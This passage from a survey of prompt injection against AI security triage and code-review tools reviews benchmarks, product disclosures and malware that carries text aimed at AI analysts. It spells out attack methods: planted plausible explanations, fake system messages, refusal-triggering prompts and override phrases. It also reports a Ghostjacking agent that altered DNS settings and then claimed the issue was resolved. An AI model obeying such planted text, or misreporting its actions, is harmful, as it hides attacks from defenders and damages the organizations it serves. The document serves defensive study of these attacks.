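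Shah also tested products that screen a model's input for prompt injection. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected 1 of the 32 items with planted commands, and Google Cloud's Model Armor detected none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI detected one and raised a false alarm on a harmless item. Amazon's product does not inspect the results of an agent's tool calls, so it never examined the logs. According to Shah, the products detected the same planted text when it appeared without the surrounding log. The timestamps, error codes and service names apparently made it look routine. A vendor's detection rate on isolated text is therefore weak evidence of how well its product detects commands planted in logs.

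*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, also scores agents on their actions, counting an attack as successful when the agent chooses an unsafe tool. Defenses that relied on the prompt or on a second model reduced unsafe choices but didn't eliminate them.

### Separating planted text from ordinary mistakes

Measuring how much harm planted text does requires giving the model the same case with and without it, as Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) did for alert triage in *StateFence*. They tested four newer models on 64 cases each, with planted text in the alerts, logs, support tickets, search results or stored notes that the model read. A label counted as wrong if it differed at all from the correct severity.

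| Model | Wrong label with planted text | Of these, right without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 36 of 64 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 of 64 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 of 64 | 12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17 of 64 | 16 |

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares report the middle column as the attack success rate, which is 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.6% for Qwen3-32B. This rate includes cases that the model also mislabeled without the planted text, which make up 20 of Claude's 34 cases and 1 of Qwen's 17. The text turned a right answer into a wrong one about equally often for both models, in 21.9% of cases for Claude and 25.0% for Qwen. Claude's larger problem was that it often got the severity wrong even without the planted text.

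These numbers should be treated with some caution. For Qwen with certain defenses switched on, the study reports more right answers spoiled by planted text than wrong answers in total. That is impossible if both counts cover the same 64 cases, so the two sets may have differed slightly. The study also counted any change in severity as a failure, so some of the failures may be as minor as rating a "critical" alert "high", which would still put it in front of an analyst.

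With planted text and no defense, 7.8% to 23.4% of summaries failed, a lower rate than for labels in every case. Pandey and Bhujang found summaries the most vulnerable of the three jobs, but the scoring may explain the difference. In the newer test, a summary passed if it covered at least half of the incident's required points and didn't rely on the planted text. If an incident has six required points, a summary can omit the intruder's login and two others and still pass. In a check of this threshold, raising it from 50% to 60% lowered the share of undefended summaries that passed from 75.0% to 70.3%. The summary results also lack the comparison with clean cases, so it's unclear how many of the failures the planted text caused.

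When Dai and Guerra-Manzanares used a filter to remove suspicious text, with no other defense, the share of wrong labels rose for all four models. For Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from 53.1% to 73.4%. They think the filter removed evidence that the model needed.

The effect was clearest when the models had to list indicators of compromise, which are the addresses, file names and other traces that identify an attack. The four models found on average between 51% and 75% of the indicators with a filter designed for summaries, and between 93.8% and 98.4% with a version that set the indicators aside before filtering.

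The full StateFence system reduced wrong labels to between 4.7% and 12.5%. It combines a filter with fixed rules that can override the model, for example by marking any sign of a misused administrator account as critical. The researchers wrote these rules by hand and say the rules may not apply beyond the scenarios tested. On records from public sources, with gpt-5.4 as the model, 8.6% of tasks failed with StateFence, compared with 13.3% to 16.4% with three existing defenses.

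### Plausible explanations and repeated attempts

Both kinds of loss also appear in an experiment with Gemini 4, one of the newest models in these studies. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the logs of a company with 200 employees, added attacks and ran the logs through a detection system. In one two-day run, the system detected 39 attacks. A model then reviewed the alerts and could close any it judged benign. If it closed every alert for an attack, analysts would never see that attack.

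With no planted text, Gemini 4 made 12 of the 39 detected attacks disappear in this way, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite made 17 disappear. Both closed about 90% of the false alarms, so a team that looked only at its workload would have seen an improvement. These figures are the closest in this section to an accidental omission rate, although they concern alerts rather than summaries.

Canale then planted text in fields that an attacker could fill in. Fixed phrases that resembled instructions had almost no effect. They caused flash-lite to close one extra case and Gemini 4 to close no extra cases. This fits what Pandey and Bhujang found for plain commands.

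Plausible explanations of the suspicious activity worked much better. In this test another model wrote the explanations, learned only whether the alert had been closed, and could try again. Canale left out the cases that the triage model closed anyway:

- Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases with no planted text. Explanations led it to close 17% of the other 24, or about 4 more, on the first attempt. Up to three further attempts gained nothing.
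- Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 cases with no planted text. Explanations led it to close 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56%, or about 15, within eight attempts.

For Gemini 4, accidental errors and planted text therefore each accounted for about 4 of the 28 cases, so a team that measured only one would have found about half the losses.

These explanations contained no instructions for the model to ignore. Under the triage prompt, the model had to treat every field as untrusted data, and it apparently did, but it still treated the explanations as true. Canale points out that such a warning cannot stop text that really is data. A filter that looks for commands would also miss these explanations. To catch a false one, a system would have to check it against something the attacker doesn't control, such as a record of approved maintenance.

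The attacker in the experiment learned what the triage model decided, which outsiders usually don't, so the first attempt is a better guide to attacks without feedback. The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for four of 24 (17%) runs from about 5% to 37%. The company was simulated and had far more attacks than a real one of its size would.

### What each study counts as success

The studies measure different events, and only some of them exclude ordinary mistakes.

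| Study | The model's job | What counts as a successful attack | Could an ordinary mistake count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Summarize retrieved logs | The summary passes on the attacker's contact address | Hardly ever |
| Pandey and Bhujang | Label, summarize or advise on one record | A benign label, a spoiled summary or advice to do nothing | Yes, but probably rarely on such obvious attacks |
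| Karanjai and colleagues | Analyze network logs | The text achieves one of four goals, including concealment | It depends on the goal |
| Shah | Investigate cloud faults | The first dangerous command matches the planted one | Hardly ever |
| Dai and Guerra-Manzanares | Triage, summarize, advise or list indicators | The model fails the task | Yes, except in the paired comparison |
| Canale | Close alerts or pass them on | The model closes a case it had kept open without the text | Mostly excluded |

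Suppose an intruder logs in with a stolen password and plants text in the log. Emerging Evaluations Project counts the attack as successful if the summary passes on the attacker's contact address, even if it also reports the login. If the summary instead describes the day's other events accurately but omits the login, the attack succeeds by Pandey and Bhujang's measure but not by Emerging Evaluations Project's. That summary could pass Dai and Guerra-Manzanares's test if it covers enough of the other points. In Shah's test, an agent that writes the same summary scores as safe if it issues no commands.

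The most useful number for choosing a triage system would be the share of decisive events that summaries of large logs omit, with and without planted text. None of these studies reports it. Canale comes closest for alerts, because he counts the attacks that analysts would never see. Shah's command rates are the least informative about omissions, but they matter a great deal to anyone who lets an agent change settings.

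Attacks that rarely succeed can still cause the worst outcome. *SentryBench* (2026) tested agents that handle public-safety reports. Obvious planted text succeeded at most 3.7% of the time against leading models with no added defense, but every success suppressed a real emergency. If attacks in a SOC followed the same pattern, each successful attack would cause the loss of a decisive event. A higher success rate in another test might consist mostly of harmless changes, such as a strange phrase in a summary.

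In the same benchmark, a defense also caused omissions. Telling the models to be cautious reduced successful attacks, but almost entirely because the models more often refused to act, and it caused the most overall harm on all three models. With this defense, a Claude Haiku model failed to act on 18% of the emergencies in call transcripts and 83% of those in terse disaster reports. Log records are even terser, so a SOC that adds such a warning should check how it changes the model's response to real attacks as well as to planted text.

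### Newer models and real pipelines

No one appears to have repeated the tests by Pandey and Bhujang or by Shah on the strongest models of late 2026. In newer results, blunt commands rarely work on leading models, as both Canale and *SentryBench* found, but text that resembles ordinary evidence still works some of the time. The success rate of such text is uncertain because the best figure for a current model rests on 24 cases.

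A study's results also depend on where it places the planted text. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write technical compliance documents. Planted text succeeded in 57.0% of trials when it was inside the source document and in 73.2% when the experimenters appended it to the prompt. An outsider who writes to a log can only put text inside the source material, so a team reading a published rate should check where the experimenters placed the text.

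Most of these experiments also skip the systems between the attacker and the model. A real SIEM may shorten, rename or drop a long field, and the search step may never retrieve the record. Pandey and Bhujang note that such changes could help or hinder an attacker. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a Salesforce poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, describes a test of the whole path. The test first established which attacker-controlled fields keep their content on the way into a production SIEM, then whether text in those fields reached the agents and changed their conclusions. The abstract reports that attackers can suppress detections, start decoy investigations and direct an agent's tool calls, but it gives no rates.

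## Product flaws, demonstrations and malware aimed at AI triage

The experiments in the last section measured success rates. Security companies also publish individual cases, such as an attack that worked on their own test system, a flaw in a product with paying customers, or a malicious file containing text addressed to a language model. Few of these cases come with a success rate, but they are better evidence of what happens in software people use and what attackers are trying.

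The weakest evidence is a demonstration on a model given only a short instruction, without the software that surrounds it in a product. A flaw in a shipped product is stronger evidence, because customers relied on the system that failed. Malware found outside a laboratory shows that someone has tried to use planted text, although the attempt may never have worked. The strongest evidence would be a confirmed case in which an attacker's planted text made a real organization's AI system hide an attack or do damage, but no such case appears to be public.

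### False addresses in log summaries

The best-known demonstration on bare models is LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from September 2025, when the team was called Trustwave SpiderLabs. It describes tests on a web server's access log, a remote-login server's log, and Windows records of failed logins. A consultant planted text in fields that any outsider can fill in, such as the browser label or the attempted username. A model given a two-sentence instruction then summarized each record for an imaginary SOC.

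In every published example, the summary replaced the real source address with a false one and didn't mention the planted text. The Windows summary also named the wrong computer, a payroll workstation, and recommended investigating the false address, which would have led an analyst to a machine that wasn't involved in the attack.

All of the summaries included the event, so by the measures used earlier they fail on faithfulness rather than omission. LevelBlue writes that planted text could also hide an attack altogether, but its examples show only altered details. A simple faithfulness check could still pass these summaries, because the false address did appear in the record, inside the planted text. To catch the error, the check would have to compare the summary with the source-address field.

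LevelBlue used a different model for each kind of log but doesn't name the models. It also doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the examples show only that the attack can work. Each printed extract contains a single record, so no other records could draw the model's attention away from the planted text.

Microsoft's documentation limits Windows usernames to 20 characters, which would leave little room for planted text. But in the consultant's tests, Windows recorded much longer usernames for failed logins, and it did the same with the field for the user's domain. LevelBlue told Microsoft, whose security response team decided that the issue didn't meet its threshold for immediate servicing. A team that relies on documented field lengths to keep planted text out should check what its own logs record.

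Seymour passed the records through a SIEM, a step LevelBlue's tests left out, so the DEF CON poster is stronger evidence than a test on a bare model. Its abstract also lists "denial of analysis", in which planted text stops an agent from reaching any conclusion. But the abstract doesn't name the fields that kept their content, the agents that the text influenced or the defenses that worked, so a SOC can't use it to check its own system.

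### A phishing link in Google's log summaries

Gemini Cloud Assist, a different product from the triage agent described earlier, explains log entries to Google Cloud customers, among other tasks. The security company Tenable reports in *The Trifecta* (2025) that the assistant read the raw text of the logs as well as their metadata.

To test whether this was dangerous, Tenable set up a mock victim and sent the victim's cloud program a request with planted text in the browser label. Google's logging service stored the request as usual. When the victim asked Cloud Assist to explain the entry, the summary included the attacker's message and a link to a fake site for stealing passwords (a phishing page). The link looked more trustworthy than one in an email because it appeared in Google's own console, in an answer the user had requested.

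The planted text was much harder to see, because Cloud Assist showed a shortened version of the prompt it had processed and users had to click "Additional prompt details" to read the rest. The assistant could also find the attacker's entry without the user selecting it. If a user asked a general question, such as what a program in their account had done most recently, the assistant could search the logs and come across the entry.

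Tenable reported the flaw on December 19, 2024, and Google said 76 days later, on March 5, 2025, that it had fixed it. Tenable's formal advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the risk as medium. According to the advisory, Google stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries. Links now appear as plain text with the web address visible. Tenable had already seen similar restrictions in other parts of Gemini.

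This fix makes phishing harder, but it acts on the model's output, not on how the model reads the log. The advisory mentions no change that would stop planted text from altering the rest of a summary. A false source address like those in LevelBlue's examples would get through because it doesn't need a link.

Tenable also believed that planted text could make the assistant look up weaknesses in a customer's account and put them in a link. The assistant had permission to run such searches, but Tenable doesn't report testing this scenario or give a success rate for the phishing attack. Tenable describes what the attacker added to the summary but not what the summary left out, so this flaw, like LevelBlue's demonstration, provides no evidence about omissions.

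### Fake error reports and coding agents

An AI agent with permission to do more than write summaries can cause damage directly, as well as mislead its user. In 2026, Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, published two studies of attacks on such agents, which it calls Agentjacking and Ghostjacking.

Agentjacking involves Sentry, a service that collects error reports from apps and websites. An app sends its reports using a key that is public by design, so anyone can copy it from a website's code and send a false report. Developers often ask a coding agent to read the reports and fix the errors. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how a single false report led agents to run an outsider's program on the developer's computer.

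The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests and worked on the widely used coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent it.

Tenet says that more than 100 agents it didn't run itself also acted on its false error reports, with confirmed cases at organizations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* and TechSpective (2026) give the figure as more than 100 companies or organizations, rather than agents. The agents were doing ordinary work for real companies, and they ran a program because of text that a stranger had put in an error report. The program was Tenet's own test code, so this falls short of confirmed harm, but it comes closer to it than any other public case in which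 planted text worked.

We can't calculate a success rate from the 100 agents because it's unclear how many agents read a false report. Tenet's count of 2,388 organizations with exposed keys doesn't supply that number, because many of them may not use a coding agent with Sentry, and an exposed key is harmless to an agent that never reads the reports.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3, 2026. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one piece of text from Tenet's tests, so an attack with different wording would presumably get past it. Sentry's position is understandable, because its job is to pass on whatever an app reports, and a real error message can contain almost anything.

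### Firewall logs that led to a takeover

Tenet presented Ghostjacking at the DEF CON conference on August 9, 2026. This attack is closer to the work of a SOC because, in its main version, the planted text arrives through a firewall log. Cloudflare's firewall blocks suspicious requests to its customers' websites and logs them word for word. In Tenet's test, an analyst asked an agent to review the blocked requests, one of which contained planted text. The agent then changed the company's DNS settings, which control where its web traffic and email go, to point to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent reported the issue as resolved.

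The firewall correctly blocked and logged the request in this test. The agent used only permissions the company had given it, so other security products had no break-in to detect. Because the agent reported the issue as resolved, an analyst who read only its report would have had no reason to look at the blocked request again.

Tenet says the attack worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code. If that means exactly ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Claude Code was using Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. In Shah's experiments with cloud logs, the same model never issued the exact planted command.

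The two tests used different logs, agent software and planted text, so the gap has no single explanation. Shah also used a fixed set of items, while Tenet searched for an attack that worked, in at least one case by having an AI agent devise one that another agent would accept. A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps trying.

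Tenet demonstrated two other versions of the attack. One used Datadog, a service that collects logs and performance data. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys that let outsiders submit records to it. In Tenet's test, a false alert led Claude Code to run a program and give away cloud passwords. The other used Sentry again, but with Sentry's own AI agent, Seer. Seer read a false error report and presented the attacker's suggested fix as its own finding. A second agent accepted that finding and ran the attacker's code.

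The Seer result matters for any triage system that passes a summary from one model to another. In a raw log, software can mark the browser label as untrusted text. Once a model restates that text in its own words, the mark is lost, and the next model receives what looks like the first model's own conclusion. The layered summaries described earlier would have the same weakness.

Some of the coverage exaggerates how many companies are exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to come from market share, since 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company that uses either service is at risk only if it has also given an agent access to the logs and the power to act on them. Tenet identified 48 organizations with a Cloudflare setup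 that might be susceptible, including six in the Fortune 500, or about 1% of those companies.

Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June 2026. According to Tenet, the three companies fixed what they could before the talk and acknowledge that they can't close the underlying gap from their side. Tenet has a commercial interest in this account because its product watches agents as they run. Anthropic, which makes Claude, fixed a separate flaw that Tenet had found in its desktop app.

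Security practitioners quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) also treat this as a design problem. They recommend that an agent that reads logs be unable to change anything. That would have prevented the DNS change in Tenet's test, but it would not stop an agent from falsely telling an analyst that an issue was resolved.

According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, all the reported Ghostjacking attacks took place in controlled laboratory tests. The evidence that they would work on a company's live systems is therefore indirect and comes mainly from Agentjacking, which relied on the same weakness.

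### Malware with text for an AI analyst

Security teams also use language models to examine suspicious files. A program extracts the code and any readable text from the file, and a model explains what the file does or judges whether it is malicious. Attackers have more control over these files than over logs, because they write the entire file.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described the first publicly known malware sample containing text meant to influence an AI model examining it. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded the sample, which its author had named Skynet, to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. The planted text was a command to ignore all earlier instructions and report that the file contained no malware.

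Check Point tried the file on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the command. This is consistent with later experiments, in which plain commands almost never worked. The malware seemed unfinished. It printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it anywhere, and it set up resources that it never used. Check Point thought it might be an experiment and could only guess at the author's motives, so the file is weak evidence even of a serious attempt.

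A sample from 2026 was much more capable. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* analyzes a program for Macs that can steal browser data, command histories and stored passwords, and that lets its operator run commands on the machine. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, attributes the program with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.

The program contains 38 fake system messages, formatted like those an AI triage tool might use internally. They report problems such as expired credentials, full disks and repeated failures. SentinelLABS believes they are meant to lead a model to treat its own session as unreliable, so that it stops early, cuts its analysis short or refuses to continue. The messages seem designed to prevent any verdict rather than to produce a false one, which was the aim of Skynet's author.

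SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the messages on any model or triage tool. It examined the file without running it and didn't have the settings the operator would supply. Earlier samples used a single block of planted text, but nothing in the report shows that 38 messages work better than one.

On June 23, 2026, a month after someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal, the site's static antivirus engines still hadn't flagged it. SentinelLABS doesn't link this to the planted text, and a new file can escape such engines for many other reasons, so it isn't evidence that the text worked.

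Another feature of macOS.Gaslight could cause more trouble for log analysis than the fake messages. The operator controls the program through the messaging service Telegram, using a secret token. Defenders who obtained the token could look up the operator's commands, so the program replaces it with a placeholder in its error messages and other output. This keeps the most useful detail out of the logs, and a better summarizer couldn't recover it.

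### When a refusal looks like a clean result

Text can also stop an analysis by exploiting a model's safety training. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes malware whose code contains a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The comment does not affect how the malware runs. It is apparently meant to make a model refuse to analyze the whole file, including the malicious code. The case became public in late August 2026 through Markovic's (2026) *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.

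BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) links the malware to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, and notes that no public report identifies a model or product that the comment defeated. Two months earlier, Ferreira's *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (2026) reported the same approach in malicious software packages.

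The damage from a refusal depends on how the software around the model handles it. If the software treats "no verdict" as "nothing found", the system fails open and the file passes. If it sends every unfinished analysis to a person, as BugsToday recommends, the planted text draws attention to the file.

Software can easily detect a refusal because the expected answer is missing, whereas a false "benign" verdict has the same form as a correct one. If a team handles refusals properly, text like that in GuardBreaker and macOS.Gaslight should therefore be less dangerous than text that changes a verdict. An analysis that the model cut short is harder to detect than a refusal because it may look complete.

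SentinelLABS advises anyone building a triage tool to treat a sample's contents as hostile and to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. The drawback of withholding content, as Dai and Guerra-Manzanares's filter showed, is that the model can't analyze it. Removing the fake messages from macOS.Gaslight would probably lose little, because they do nothing when the program runs, but a filter has to recognize them first. The messages are also a clue that the program is malicious, since an ordinary program has no reason to contain text aimed at an AI analyst.

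By October 2026 the practice was common enough to have a name. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) uses the term "AI-analysis evasion" for techniques that malware authors are developing to obstruct automated analysis by AI. These cases show that attackers expect defenders to use language models, but there is no public report of Skynet, macOS.Gaslight or GuardBreaker fooling a real triage tool.

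### No confirmed harm to a defender

In one further known case, a real attacker aimed planted text at a working AI triage system. In late February 2026, someone attacked several public software projects, including some of Datadog's. According to Datadog, the attacker claimed to be an AI agent. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), a summary of Datadog's account, describes two issues, or problem reports, that the attacker filed with one project. Their text was meant to make an AI system that sorts issues relabel all of them and change who controls the code. The model, Claude, identified the text as a manipulation attempt and sorted the issues as usual.

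Confirmed harm would require a real attacker, a real system and text that worked. Each public case lacks at least one of these.

| Case | Did a real attacker write the text? | Did it reach a product or live system? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LevelBlue's log summaries | No | No | Yes, at least once for each kind of log |
| Gemini Cloud Assist | No | Yes, with a mock victim | Yes, rate unknown |
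| Agentjacking | No | Yes, including at outside companies | Yes, on more than 100 agents |
| Ghostjacking | No | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes, about 9 times in 10 |
| Skynet | Unclear | Unknown | No, in tests on two models |
| macOS.Gaslight | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| GuardBreaker | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Datadog's issue triage | Yes | Yes | No |

All the successes in the table come from researchers, who have reason to publish them. The text known to come from real attackers either failed or has no known result. This may be because real attackers have so far been less skilled at this than researchers, or because their successes haven't come to light. The table can't distinguish between these explanations.

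The cases are also poor evidence about whether attacks make summaries omit events. The successful attacks changed an address, added a link or made an agent run something. None of the public accounts shows a product's summary leaving out an intrusion because of planted text. The closest case is the Ghostjacking agent that reported an issue as resolved, but that was a laboratory test, and the agent made the report after causing damage itself.

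Harm would be hard to confirm even if it had happened. Someone would have to discover the intrusion some other way, go back to the logs, find the planted text and establish that the model had read it. To rule out an ordinary mistake, they would then have to run the same records through the same model without the text. They can do this only if the organization keeps its models' prompts and answers, and even then it may prefer not to publish the result.

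Damage caused by an agent may be easier to notice but harder to trace. Many agents work with an employee's credentials, so the system records their changes under the employee's name. Jeff Brown, a practitioner quoted by IANS, calls this "attribution collapse". If an investigator at a real company found DNS settings altered as they were in Tenet's test, they might start by questioning the analyst who had asked the agent to review the firewall log.

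## AI code reviewers and text written to reassure them

Language models also review code before it goes into use. On sites such as GitHub, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, and an AI reviewer comments on it or recommends approving or rejecting it. By late 2025, about one pull request in seven involved an AI reviewer, according to an industry report cited in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026). If an attacker adds a flaw, the flawed lines are the decisive event, and everyone who installs the program may receive them if the reviewer misses them.

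### What the reviewer reads and who writes it

AI code reviewers read more than the diff (the list of changed lines). *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used tools. PR-Agent puts the contributor's title, branch name and description in the same message as the diff, and CodeRabbit also includes comments and the verdicts of other scanners. Reviewers built on a general coding agent, such as Claude Code, can search the project's other files, its history and the web.

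| What the reviewer may read | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Changed lines, including code comments (notes for human readers that don't affect how the program runs) | The contributor |
| Title, description, branch name and commit messages (notes saved with each change) | The contributor |
| Author's name and email address | The contributor, who can often forge them unless the project requires signed changes |
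| Linked issues, which report problems or request features | Anyone, on most public projects |
| Unchanged files and project history | Earlier contributors |
| Results of tests and scanners | The project's own systems, although a description can make false claims about them |
| Instructions to the reviewer | The project's maintainers |

A pull request usually contains far less text than a day of logs, so a model can often read all of it. But developers are expected to explain in the description why a change is needed and safe, so a filter can't treat such claims as suspicious, as it might in a browser label. For many public projects, an attacker can also run a private copy of the reviewer and see how it responds, whereas outsiders rarely learn the output of a SOC's triage model.

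Defenders also have an advantage in code review, because they can check claims about code. If a description says that the program validates a password elsewhere, someone can look for that code or run the program. Claims in a log are often harder to check, because the record is all that remains of the event.

Attackers can plant text that gives an AI code reviewer instructions or convinces it that harmful code is safe. The reviewer can also miss a small harmful change among many harmless ones, even without planted text.

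### Text that gives orders

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed an attack called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that text in comments could hijack Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent when they ran on GitHub's automation service. The attack's success against three companies' products suggests a shared weakness in design. Like the product flaws in the previous section, the disclosure shows that an attack can work, but not how often. It also concerns agents being hijacked, which is a different problem from agents overlooking a flaw.

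Attackers have also put text aimed at AI scanners in published software. In late 2025 Koi Security found an example in a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package posed as an extension of a popular code-checking tool. It contained an instruction for AI models to disregard what they knew and accept the code as legitimate, which the program itself never used. Koi Security's scanner flagged the package because of that instruction.

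According to The Hacker News (2025), people had downloaded the package 18,988 times since February 2024, and it was still available in December 2025. Planted text is unlikely to explain why it stayed up, because the registry had failed to act on a correct warning for 21 months. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, had listed the package as malicious since February 20, 2024, and warned that any computer running it should be considered fully compromised.

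Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, found a more extreme case in March 2026. Some users had filled scripts for tunneling internet traffic with thousands of lines of notices to AI in several languages. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested this tactic by adding false safety notices to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, in 18,400 trials on seven unnamed models.

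A few notices lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Very large numbers of notices often raised detection rates, because models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. One leading model's rate rose from 67% to 76%. With that many notices, some leading models also returned garbled answers or refusals, which is dangerous if the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as approval.

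Cloudflare concludes that notices work best when they make up a tiny share of a script. The models' average detection rate was 67.3% without notices, 53.3% when notices made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. File size could explain much of this pattern, because a given number of notices makes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models missed most malicious code in the largest files even without notices. The test included no harmless scripts, so it did not measure false alarms.

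### A test in which comments barely mattered

False comments in code have sometimes had almost no effect on AI reviewers. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one known flaw. Eight models reviewed each program both without comments and with false ones, such as a claim that a security team had approved the code.

| Model | Flaws found without comments | Flaws found with misleading comments |
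|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. More elaborate comments, tested on 30 of the programs, did no better. Some flaws were hard to detect regardless of the comments. Four of the five commercial models missed one that revealed secret data through the program's running time, even when the code had no comments. For these models and programs, accidental misses were a bigger problem than being deceived by comments.

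With 100 programs, the test could have failed to detect a modest effect. If comments had made a model miss five more flaws and find no new ones, the result would still have been just short of statistical significance. The average change can also be near zero when many individual results change. With misleading comments, Llama 3.3 70B missed 12 flaws it had found before and found 11 it had missed, though some of this may be variation between runs.

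The programs were also easy in some respects, since most had 15 to 60 lines and conventional scanners could find every flaw. Thornton wrote the comments in advance and didn't adapt them to any model. Thornton counted an answer as correct if it contained a keyword for the flaw, and didn't measure false alarms.

### Detection and false alarms fall together

Alexopoulos and colleagues found much larger effects when they told models directly that code was secure. They used 247 files with known flaws and 250 in which developers had fixed such flaws. One condition used a neutral prompt, and another used a prompt that firmly stated the file was free of a particular kind of flaw.

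| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral → "secure" | Fixed files flagged, neutral → "secure" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% |

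The right-hand column shows that the detectors were poor even without reassurance, so the middle column alone gives the misleading impression that reassurance ruined good ones. Given a neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged nearly every file, whether or not developers had fixed it, so its 97.2% detection rate meant very little. In a manual check of 240 flags on fixed files, 75% were false alarms and the rest pointed to other genuine bugs.

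Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked whether the models had identified the right flaw. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 54.0% of the flawed files it flagged, or about 52% of all flawed files. When told the code was secure, it flagged fewer flawed files but identified the right flaw in 61.5% of them, or about 55% of all flawed files. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of all flawed files was about 41% under the neutral prompt and 44% after reassurance. Reassurance therefore didn't reduce the number of real flaws these two models identified, perhaps because the prompt named the kind of flaw that was supposedly absent. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, identified only 8 of the 247 flaws after reassurance.

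Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models on 435 pairs of flawed and harmless code samples in C and C++, varying the prompt's information about the author, the purpose of the review and the result of an earlier scan. Detection and false alarms rose or fell together. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that a scan had marked the code vulnerable, rather than safe, raised its detection rate by 28 percentage points and its false alarm rate by 32. The same change lowered GPT-5.2's rates by 9 and 11 points.

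Across all models and conditions, a one-point rise in detection came with a rise of almost exactly one point in false alarms. Between 49% and 55% of flagged samples were flawed, compared with half of all samples. The surrounding text mostly changed how often a model flagged code, not how well it distinguished flawed code from harmless code.

Reassurance can still do harm, because a reviewer that becomes less willing to flag anything lets an attacker's change through. Shahriar and colleagues also simulated a review tool and forged the information that accompanied each change. In the worst case, the reviewer then missed 97% of the flaws it had previously detected. Flaws that required the model to follow a program's logic were generally more affected than those with a recognizable pattern, which may help explain why Thornton's comments had so little effect.

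### Believing assurances but checking alarms

A specific claim about the code can have a different effect from a general reassurance. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, built a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it, and gave its findings to language models. They then replaced some findings with false assurances that the code contained a safety check it lacked, or with false alarms that a check was missing when it was there. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and fixed functions and 11 model configurations.

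False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true findings about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because models tended to look for the check that was said to be missing and find it. The models could have tested the assurances in the same way, but they disputed them much less often.

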